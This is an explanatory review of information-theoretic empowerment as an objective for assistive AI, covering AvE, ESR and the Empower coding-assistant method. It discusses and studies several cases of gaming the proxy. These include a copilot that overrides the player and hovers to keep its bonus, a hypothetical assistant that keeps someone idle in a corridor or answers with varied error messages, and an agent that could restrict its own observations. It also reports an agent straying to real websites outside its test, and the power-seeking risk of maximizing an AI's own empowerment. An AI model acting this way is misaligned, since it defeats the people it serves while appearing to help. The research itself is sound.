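# Human-empowerment objectives for assistive AI and relational accounts of power

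## Background: power as ability, power as relation, and empowerment in bits

An assistive agent, or assistant, is a robot or program trained to help a person act. Some assistants work beside the person and move obstacles out of the way, while others share the controls of a machine. The assistant often has to help without knowing what the person is trying to do. The common approach is goal inference, in which the assistant watches the person's actions, keeps a probability for each goal on a list of candidates, and helps with the likeliest one. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe how this can fail. The true goal may be missing from the list, or the person may not behave as the assistant's model of people assumes, and the assistant then helps with the wrong goal.

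Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want B. They propose that the robot instead widen the range of places the person can reach, which doesn't require knowing where the person is going. The robot should then open both B and C. It can leave A shut because A is too small for the person, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

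This robot tries to increase empowerment, a quantity from information theory measured in bits. In feminist theory, the word means a capacity to transform oneself and strengthen others. From here on, "empowerment" refers only to the formal quantity. How fully this quantity captures what people mean by power depends first on which kind of power they have in mind.

### Three senses of power

Power-to is the ability to bring something about. Someone with a car and a licence has the power to get to the coast, even on days when she stays at home. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) describes Thomas Hobbes's definition of power, a person's present means to some future good, as a classic statement of this idea.

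Power-over is the ability to affect or constrain what another person does or can do. For example, a café manager who sets the rota decides whether a waiter has Sunday free. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The sociologist Max Weber described power as the ability to carry out one's will despite resistance. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, objects that Weber's version conflates power over someone with power to prevail against opposition. The manager, for example, has power over the waiter even if the waiter never thinks to object.

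Power-with is the ability people have by acting together, which none of them has alone. For example, four neighbours can get a piano up a staircase. The idea goes back to Mary Parker Follett and, in different terms, to Hannah Arendt. Abizadeh defines power-with more broadly, as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of others, and includes some kinds of coordination that fall short of deliberate joint action.

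Theorists used to argue over which of these was the real meaning of "power". In *The new concepts of power?*, Pansardi and Bindi (2021) reviewed recent work and found that writers now treat them as three separate concepts. The three still occur together in practice. If the café's waiters agree to refuse Sunday shifts, acting together gives them power over the manager, which fits Abizadeh's thesis that power-with can be a ground of power-over.

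Empowerment is a number assigned to one person in one situation. On its face, it measures power-to, whatever one thinks of the older dispute over whether power is something people possess or a relation between them.

### States, actions and information

The formal work describes the world as a series of states. A state describes how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses, such as which room the person is in and perhaps whether the lamp is on. At each step the person takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. The move may involve chance, so the model contains a table that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Empowerment depends on keeping the person's policy separate from the table of how the world responds.

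Three quantities from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon devised for communication lines, do the rest. The first is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all the values that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions can identify one of four. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits. Unequal probabilities give values in between, such as 1.5 bits for probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter.

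Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If X and Y are independent, knowing X doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Y, so the mutual information is zero. If X completely determines Y, the mutual information equals the entropy of Y.

A channel, in Shannon's sense, is anything that takes in a signal X and gives out a signal Y with known probabilities. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal; a sender who always transmits the same one conveys nothing. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible choice of those frequencies:

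C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish causes from effects. People carry umbrellas on days when the streets are wet, so each fact is informative about the other, but carrying an umbrella does not wet the street. Salge, Glackin and Polani's (2013) introduction to the field, *Empowerment*, therefore requires that the probabilities come from intervention, which means setting X to a value and observing Y, with common causes ruled out.

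### The definition of empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in a paper also titled *Empowerment*, applied channel capacity to action. They treated a sequence of actions as the signal that an agent sends and the situation some steps later as the signal that comes back. In the form that Du and colleagues use for a person in state s, the definition reads:

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

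The mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the final state Sₙ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The empowerment of s is the largest value this can take over all probability distributions on those sequences. The maximising distribution is used to calculate empowerment, not to predict behaviour. If a person goes to the kitchen every time, their actions have zero entropy, so the mutual information between what they actually do and where they end up is zero. Their empowerment can still be high, because it depends on what they could do.

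Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose drive that an animal or robot could follow on its own behalf. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Researchers later used the same formula for assistants that raise someone else's empowerment.

The following example is not from a paper, but its values follow from the formulas above. A person stands in a corridor with four doors, each to a different room. They have one step and must use it to try one of the doors, so they have four possible actions. We compare three versions of the building. In the first, every door works. In the second, each attempt fails half the time and leaves the person in the corridor. In the third, a robot carries the person to the kitchen whichever door they try. If the person tries the four doors equally often, the calculation is as follows.

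| Situation | Uncertainty about the final state | Uncertainty left once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every door works | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each attempt fails half the time | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A robot carries the person to the kitchen | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first row is the simple case, in which nothing is random. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinct reachable states, here log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two doors into the same room would count once, for the same reason that Du and colleagues' robot could ignore door D. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the options adds one bit, so going from one room to two adds a full bit, while going from three to four adds only about 0.42.

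In the second row, the person ends in the corridor with probability one half and in each room with probability one eighth, so the final state has an entropy of 2 bits. Once we know which door they tried, that room and the corridor are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and no other probabilities of choosing the four doors would make it higher. The final state identifies the door half the time and otherwise gives no information about it, so the mutual information is always half the entropy of the actions, which is at most 2 bits for four actions.

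The third row is zero even if the kitchen is where the person wanted to go. It would also be zero if the robot carried them to a room chosen at random. The final state would then be as uncertain as in the first row, but knowing the person's action would not reduce that uncertainty. Du and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a hallway full of heavy objects, where a robot can clear a path or pick the person up and carry them through. They accept that either may be appropriate, depending on the circumstances, but their objective favours clearing the path.

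All these numbers depend on what counts as part of the final state. Suppose the person can also switch a lamp on or off on the way in. If the state records the lamp, there are eight final states and empowerment is 3 bits; otherwise there are still four, and it is 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent's own sensor registers at the end. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

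Salge and colleagues report an experiment that shows this effect. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle that it can push. If the agent can sense where the box is, its empowerment is higher near the box. If it cannot, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as though the box were not there. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to sense explicit by treating the "sensor" as a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. For an assistant, somebody has to make that selection on the person's behalf.

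### How far ahead, and with or without looking

The number n in the definition is the time horizon, the number of steps between the present and the future state being considered. Salge and colleagues illustrate its effect with a ten-by-ten maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. At a horizon of five steps, the squares range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from about 11 to about 46 reachable squares, and the best-connected parts of the maze stand out. At a horizon of one step, only the adjacent walls matter, so an agent in a small closed room can score the same as one in an open field. At a hundred steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one position to another.

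The cost of the calculation limits the horizon too. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten.

The definition above also assumes that the person commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance. Researchers call this the open-loop form; in the closed-loop form, later actions may depend on what has happened so far. To see how large the difference can be, suppose a lift brings the person up to a round hall with the four rooms off it, and the lift doors open on one of the four sides at random. The person's actions are "first door on the left", "second door on the left" and so on round the hall. If they must choose an action before the lift opens, they will end up in each room one time in four whatever they choose, so they have 0 bits of influence over the final room. If they can look around first, they can reach any room every time, so they have 2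 bits.

Most of the early work used the open-loop form because it is far easier to compute. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that the two forms would differ little in most settings. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) adopts the closed-loop form because people adjust their actions to what they observe. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which sums over time steps the information that the actions so far provide about the next state beyond what the earlier states already provide. It also counts the whole path instead of only the final state. The result is never smaller than the open-loop value, because the policies considered in the maximum include every fixed plan and the path includes the final state.

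Counting the whole path raises the score of the person who had to choose blind to 2 bits, even though they still cannot get to the room they want. This is because the path includes the side on which the lift opened, and anyone who knows that side and the final room can work out which number the person chose.

### Three ways for a measure to fail

A measure may have no term for a kind of power. The formula for empowerment contains one person's possible actions, the states that may follow, and the probabilities that connect them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that it contains no variable for goals. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the person has any use for the four rooms. The formula alone shows this, without any experiment. The omission may do little harm on its own, because in a house where every room is useful, counting rooms is a fair substitute for counting the things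 a person can get done.

A measure can do harm when it ranks situations wrongly. Access to four empty storerooms gives 2 bits of empowerment and access to a kitchen and a bedroom gives 1 bit, though anyone who needs to eat and sleep would choose the kitchen and bedroom. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a starker case, in which a robot can either let a person reach four goals or block the way to them and provide a board of seven switches that serve no goal. Over three steps the board gives 9 bits, because at each step the person has eight options: flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone. Access to the goals gives about 3.7 bits. A robot that chose between the two by empowerment would therefore provide the board, leaving the person unable to reach any of the goals when it could have let them reach whichever one they pursued.

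A measure can also rank every situation correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour when an assistant maximizes it. In the corridor example, if the person can also wait in the corridor and each door locks behind whoever goes through it, the corridor has five possible next states, or about 2.3 bits, and a locked room has one, or 0 bits. This ranks the person's options correctly, since they can reach any room from the corridor but cannot leave a locked bedroom. But Du and colleagues' method adds the person's current empowerment to the assistant's reward at every step, alongside a term for other requirements such as avoiding collisions. Without that second term, the assistant would receive 2.3 bits for each step the person spends in the corridor and nothing once they have gone to bed. Blocking the doors would not raise its total, provided the calculation took the blockage into account, because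 the corridor would then also be worth 0 bits. Keeping the person talking in the corridor would raise it, because conversation leaves every door open and the formula counts where the person could go, whether or not they ever go there.

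## Assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment

### From robot laws to a reward

The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories follow three laws, which require them not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect themselves when this doesn't conflict with the first two duties. A robot could follow such laws only if someone had defined harm and obedience precisely enough for a machine. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing the laws with three quantities that a robot could calculate. The robot would keep the person's empowerment high, since injury and confinement both reduce what a person can do. It would keep its own empowerment high, which would give it a reason to avoid damage. As a substitute for obedience, it would also preserve how much the person's actions influence the robot's own future state.

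Du and colleagues connect the proposal to earlier work on video games in which a companion character supported the player. The game designers had measured the companion's influence over the player, whereas Salge and Polani measured the person's influence over the robot.

Du and colleagues then trained assistants on the person's empowerment and tested them with real users, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. The reward has two parts:

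R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)

Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the person's state. R_original covers the other requirements, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the coefficient c_emp sets the weight of that estimate. The assistant doesn't need a model of how the person chooses actions, because it treats those actions as part of how the world changes.

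E_human is difficult to calculate at every step of training. In a small grid, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 random trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. That count is meaningless in a continuous world, where no two trajectories end in exactly the same place, so there they simulated random trajectories from the current state and used the variance of the end points as a proxy. They checked the proxy against the known empowerment of a pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was balanced upright.

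Variance and empowerment can still disagree. In an example that is not from the paper, two rooms ten metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres, and access to them gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. Four rooms in a row at one-metre intervals have a variance of only 1.25 square metres, but access to them gives 2 bits. Variance also cannot separate the person's influence from chance. A robot that carried someone to one of the four rooms at random would score as well as one that let the person choose a room. Du and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the noise is small and about equal everywhere.

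### Heavy blocks and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues first tested their assistant in a gridworld. A simulated person headed straight for a goal square, but blocks too heavy for the person to move stood in the way. The assistant could slide a block into any free neighbouring square but could not see which square was the goal. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the goal from a set of candidate squares. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

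| Assistant | Person in the centre, four blocks | Person in a corner, two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27 steps) | 90% (4.35 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% (2.57 steps) | 100% (4.35 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% (3.3 steps) | 92% (4.51 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8 steps) | 100% (5.24 steps) |
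| Variance proxy | 100% (6.71 steps) | 99% (8.79 steps) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91 steps) | 100% (4.1 steps) |

Goal inference always succeeded and was quicker than empowerment when its list was short and correct, but it failed in about half the trials in the centre when the list was long or wrong. The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps in the top row cover only the half that succeeded.

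The failures happened when the assistant, mistaken or unsure about the goal, pushed a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so it never corrected itself. An assistant maximizing empowerment would have moved the block, because a block beside the person takes away a square they could step onto. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

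The grid suits empowerment well because every goal is a square, and freeing a trapped person helps with nearly all of them. The assistant therefore loses little by not knowing which square the person wants. In the centre, this adds about two steps compared with an assistant that has the right short list of possible goals.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The player can only switch a main engine and two side thrusters on or off, and most people find the game very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot that shared the controls. It let the player's input through unless it estimated that the input was worse than the best available action by more than a set margin. The copilot was not given the location of the flags, but it kept a record of the player's last 20 inputs.

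Both versions of the copilot received a reward for landing at the right site. One also received the variance bonus, calculated from ten random trajectories at each state, with c_emp set to 0.001, the value that had worked best in simulation. With simulated pilots, the benefit of the bonus depended on the pilot's flaw. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with the copilot trained without the bonus and 30.7% with the copilot trained with it. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the success rates were similar, at 38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it.

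Twenty people then each played 25 practice rounds, followed by 50 rounds with each copilot. The researchers balanced the order of the copilots across participants, and the copilots kept learning during play. Participants landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained on the bonus (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained on the bonus had made parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher with it too (4.7 versus 3.6), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

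Doubling the landing rate is a substantial result, but it does not quite measure the person's empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the player and the copilot steer the same craft. The bonus measures how widely the craft's final position can vary, regardless of who is steering. The participants' comments are consistent with this. They described a steadier craft but less control over the side thrusters, and most of them could work with that trade-off.

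With a larger coefficient on the empowerment bonus, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing the landing altogether. A craft in the air can still land in many places, but it can't move once it has landed, so a copilot that mainly maximizes the bonus is rewarded for keeping the player flying. The same incentive would lead a robot to keep someone talking in a corridor with four open doors, where the person can still go through any of them.

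Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) took a related approach with simulated agents. Their assistant estimated how many states another agent could reach. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) groups their work with AvE as research that either left out bystanders or treated them as adversaries.

### Effective empowerment

Random simulation becomes less useful as a world gets bigger, because a few random trajectories cover a shrinking share of what could happen. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore changed the quantity as well as the method of estimating it. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the actions a person actually tends to take and the states that follow. For a single moment it is:

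I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at time t and s⁺ is a state some number of steps later. That number is random, drawn from a geometric distribution that makes near futures likelier than distant ones. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 controls how far ahead it tends to reach; at 0.9 the average is about ten steps. The full objective adds up these amounts over the whole interaction, with later moments counting for less:

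E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the assistant. This definition measures how much difference the person's choices make under those policies as they are, whereas the original definition includes a maximum.

A variation on the four-door corridor, not taken from the paper, shows what the change does. Suppose a person goes to the kitchen half the time and to the bedroom half the time, and never tries the other two doors. Their empowerment is 2 bits and their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If a robot then locks the two unused doors, empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits, since the person can reach the kitchen or the bedroom or stay in the corridor. Effective empowerment remains at 1 bit because the person's behavior has not changed.

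Myers and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving out the maximum. A program can record what people do and what happens next, but it has no records of the more capable policies they might have followed. They also think the change improves the objective itself, because the assistant then helps people reach the states they want instead of all states. This is true only to the extent that people's present behaviour shows what they want. If someone has never tried a door because it has always been stuck, the room behind it doesn't count toward their measured empowerment until they start trying the handle.

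Myers and colleagues estimate the quantity by contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell true pairs from false ones. They take one moment from recorded play, including the actions chosen then, and a state from later in the same run. They mix this later state with later states from other moments, and the network has to pick the right one. It converts the moment and each candidate state into lists of numbers, and scores how well each state's list matches the moment's. After enough training, the score approximates, up to an additive constant, the logarithm of how many times more likely the later state is after this moment than in general.

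The network learns two such scores. One takes account of the person's action and the other leaves it out, though both include the assistant's action. Subtracting them cancels the general likelihood of the state, and what remains, again up to a constant, is:

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_H, a_R) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ]

This is how much the person's action a_H changed the probability of what followed, given the assistant's action a_R. Its average is the mutual information. In the corridor, suppose a person who tries all four doors equally often has ended up in the kitchen. That outcome had a probability of 1/4 before we knew which door they tried and 1 afterwards, so the logarithm of the ratio is 2 bits. If a robot carries the person to the kitchen whichever door they try, both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is zero.

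The assistant receives this difference as its reward. Training alternates between improving the estimate and improving the assistant's policy. The method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). An assistant that took whichever action was most empowering at the next step did far worse than one that planned ahead. A theorem in the paper links effective empowerment to the person's average reward, under strong assumptions about which goals people have.

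### Larger grids and a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues repeated the gridworld test with more obstacles. With two blocks, AvE and ESR reached about the same final reward, and AvE learned faster. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did clearly better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference and a method that infers the person's reward also failed on every version except the easiest. AvE's perfect scores in 2020 therefore depended on the small size of the task.

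They then used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play stood in for the person and prepared the dishes, while the assistant carried ingredients and plates. They measured success by the game's own reward.

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
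| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest reward in all three kitchens. The random assistant is the more informative baseline, because it beat AvE in all three and reward inference in two. ESR's reward was between 21% and 40% higher than the random assistant's. Myers and colleagues also describe one run in which the trained assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added an onion to the same pot, although a second pot was almost full. Finishing the second pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the other cook made that cook's choice of pot matter more, which is what the reward the assistant was trained on measures.

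No real people took part in these experiments. ESR also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which is easier in a game, where every move is a button press, than in a house. Myers and colleagues warn that the setup also assumes the person and the assistant see the same state. An assistant that could restrict its own observations might raise the estimate without helping the person.

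### Coding assistants

Tests on language models, which are programs that predict text, began in 2025. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained one to suggest code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. Ellis and colleagues wanted their assistant to write the predictable parts and stop wherever the programmer had a decision to make.

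In this setup, the state is the text of the program so far. The person acts by accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestion and then typing some text, or by declaring the program finished. The actions are thus small edits to a file, and they don't include choosing what the program is for or whether to write it at all.

Their training method, which they call Empower, never computes what a person could do with the program. It goes through existing code and decides how much of it the assistant should learn to write. From a random point in a program, the method looks at the tokens that come next (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models work with). It takes the longest stretch for which

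−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

where π̂ is the probability that a language model gives to those tokens, and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. The assistant then trains on that stretch as the correct suggestion.

Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that the model gives the next five tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, each given the tokens before it. The first four together have a probability of about 0.83, and all five about 0.25. Ellis and colleagues used an η of 0.32 in their simulations, which corresponds to a minimum probability of about 0.8. With that minimum, the assistant would learn to write the first four tokens and leave the programmer to choose the fifth, where several continuations are presumably reasonable.

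They justify this by an inequality:

I(next text ; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next text | text so far)

The left side is the effective empowerment of the person who types the next piece of text. It cannot exceed the entropy on the right, which is low when the text is predictable. Typing a line that everybody would type gives the programmer almost no influence over how the program turns out, so they lose little if the assistant types it.

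This supports handing over the predictable text, but it is weaker evidence about the influence of the text that remains. High entropy allows for influence but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a programmer's choice between two variable names is hard to predict but may make no difference. Ellis and colleagues call the estimate rough, and it relies on a single sample and on a language model's predictions to determine what is obvious.

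The training material was 4,138 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, each with one attempted solution. The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote those solutions, so the "human" text that the assistant learned to complete did not come from people. Gemma-3-27B also played the programmer in the simulated evaluation, which used 554 problems from a coding benchmark. It added at most ten tokens per turn, for up to 50 turns per problem. The table shows the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

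| Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Trained on the next 10 tokens | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

The columns for fixed lengths are the most important comparison because those assistants learned from the same solutions as Empower. Familiarity with the simulated programmer's habits therefore cannot explain Empower's lead, and where a suggestion stops seems to make a real difference. The lead was less consistent when a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer. The Llama assistant still did far better with Empower, solving 28.2% of problems against 17.0% without training. But Qwen3-8B solved 21.8% with Empower and 19.8% with no training and a limit of ten tokens per suggestion, a gap of about one standard error.

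The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned assistant. The rates in the table above give an improvement of about 117% for the 20-token version. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* no longer includes the 192% figure and relies on the study with real programmers.

In that study, eighteen people were each given one of two Python problems, simulating either a player crossing a grid with lava in it or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

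| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant, as were the differences in acceptance and deletion. Participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, by 61% to 39%, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. In recordings that Ellis and colleagues published alongside the paper, the untrained assistant's suggestions were often based on wrong assumptions about what the user intended.

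Participants evidently preferred Empower, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the empowerment objective, because Empower's suggestions were also about half as long and much less frequent. The study did not include an assistant that was simply brief, and Ellis and colleagues suspect that people accept short suggestions more readily. Participants had also worked on the problem before using either assistant, and someone who already has a solution in mind has less use for a long suggestion.

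The study with people also used a different threshold from the simulations. Ellis and colleagues chose an η of 4 because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. This lowers the minimum probability from about 0.8 to one sixteenth, so in the five-token example, the assistant would learn to write the uncertain fifth token as well. It would still be more restrained than the untrained model, but much less restrained than an assistant that completes only what is obvious.

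The study measured only the suggestions and how people received them. It did not estimate the participants' empowerment or record whether they solved more problems or could solve a different one afterwards. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to assistants that act on their own, which would carry out a step whenever the person would predictably have taken it. A wrong prediction would do more harm there, since a programmer can ignore a line of suggested code but may not notice a step that the assistant has already taken.

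### Measuring the assistant's own empowerment

Empowerment can also be calculated for the assistant instead of the person. Ellis and colleagues mention the danger that training an assistant to raise its own empowerment would make it seek power in general. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured empowerment in language models that use websites and software tools, but did not train the models to raise it. They wanted to find out whether it could serve as a test of ability that needs no list of tasks. An action here is what the model writes or does in one turn, such as clicking a link or calling a tool, and the calculation does not include any human's actions.

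Their estimator adapts ESR's contrastive method to text. In text, unlike in a grid, the same state can be described in different words, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", and a program that counts states would count these as two. Song and colleagues therefore first convert each description into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so that paraphrases end up close together. In small puzzles where they could calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates ranked the states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

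Higher effective empowerment generally went with better performance. When Song and colleagues stopped a model from reasoning in writing before each move, its effective empowerment in a block-pushing grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its reward fell too. They also compared four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. The models included GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94.

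They also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access to something important. They altered a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in with them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, but the estimate can be because it is approximate. The estimator had no information about which actions were logins, so a similar score might help people monitor an assistant for steps that greatly extend its control.

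On other tasks, effective empowerment was misleading. On the fourth WebArena site, an online shop, it was high for every model and unrelated to success, perhaps because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. On the imitation Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B did badly at the tasks but still scored well on effective empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it went to websites outside the test, including the real Reddit.

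The most instructive failure came from a customer-service test in which agents had to use software tools for a retailer. All three models succeeded in only 3 to 7% of cases, and the smaller models had the higher effective empowerment. They kept making up invalid tool calls, and different calls produced different error messages, so each action was highly informative about what the model would see next but didn't help a customer. An assistant rewarded for a person's effective empowerment could use the same loophole by answering each of the person's requests with a different error message. The person's actions would then determine what happened next, but the person would still get nothing done.

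## Whether reachable futures measure what a person can achieve

An assistant that raises a person's empowerment should leave them better able to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. In the gridworlds this was true almost by design, because every square the person could reach was also a possible goal. Most environments are not like that, so a claim about people in general needs an argument. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the paper that introduced ESR, offers one as a theorem.

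### A guarantee about average reward

The theorem concerns people who want different things. A reward function R gives every state a number for how much a particular person values it, and the model draws R at random from a whole population of such functions. J is the reward that people collect on average across this population when they work with the assistant. The theorem relates J to effective empowerment, E:

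√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and β measures how strongly people favour actions that bring more reward. When β is near zero, they act almost at random. Rearranging the formula gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so an assistant that quadruples effective empowerment doubles the reward the theorem guarantees. Actual reward need not double, or even rise, because it may already have been far above the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee also covers only the average, so an assistant could meet it while making things worse for somebody with an unusual goal.

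The proof assumes a long horizon, with γ close to 1, though the theorem doesn't specify how close. It also assumes that rewards are distributed uniformly over states, as though each person had the same fixed amount of reward to divide among all the states and every division were equally likely. This excludes a world in which most differences between states matter to nobody. For example, if the state records where each speck of dust lies, every exact arrangement of dust is as likely to be valuable as any other. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. To apply the correction, an assistant would have to know something about people's goals, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

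The other assumption is that every state is reachable, meaning that some combination of policies gives each state a positive chance of occurring. The proof uses this to treat the distant future as settling into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where the person started. This excludes settings where some changes are irreversible, such as a household in which vases break and people die. A game that keeps restarting from random positions meets the condition automatically.

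Because the proof uses a long horizon, the distant future in it does not depend on any single action once R is fixed. An action still gives information about that future, but only because it is evidence of what the person wants. Buying a fishing rod today suggests that someone will spend part of next year beside a river, but they will go more because they like fishing than because of this one purchase. The guarantee therefore depends on how much people's actions reveal about their goals, which can differ from how much those actions change what happens.

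### From attaining goals to influencing the future

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate these quantities and put them in order. They start from a list of N goals, such as reaching each of four rooms. The person holds one goal, each equally likely, and the robot doesn't know which. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal, G, and the whole path of states that follows, ξ. It measures how much an onlooker could learn about the goal by watching what happens, and with four equally likely goals it cannot exceed 2 bits. The main result is a chain of inequalities:

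B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

How often people attain their goals gives a lower bound on goal revelation. Goal revelation is no higher than realised influence, which is the directed information from the actions people actually take to the path. Realised influence is no higher than closed-loop empowerment.

Empowerment comes out largest because it takes the best of all possible ways of behaving, and people's real behaviour is one of those ways. Realised influence is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The floor, B, comes from a guessing game. Suppose the onlooker always guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, so the path must contain information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing, turns the success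 rate into bits. In its simplest form the floor is:

B = log₂ N − h(q) − q · log₂(N − 1)

Here q is the average probability of failure and h(q) is the entropy of an event with that probability. The formula assumes that no path satisfies two goals at once. B is zero when people fail so often that the onlooker might as well guess at random. It is 2 bits with four goals and no failures, and about 0.53 bits with two goals and a failure rate of 10%.

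The chain implies that someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they pursue must have at least 2 bits of empowerment, so anyone with less does not have that certainty. Having 2 bits or more does not show that a person has it, because each quantity in the chain can be large while the one to its left is zero.

### Useless switches and a machine wired backwards
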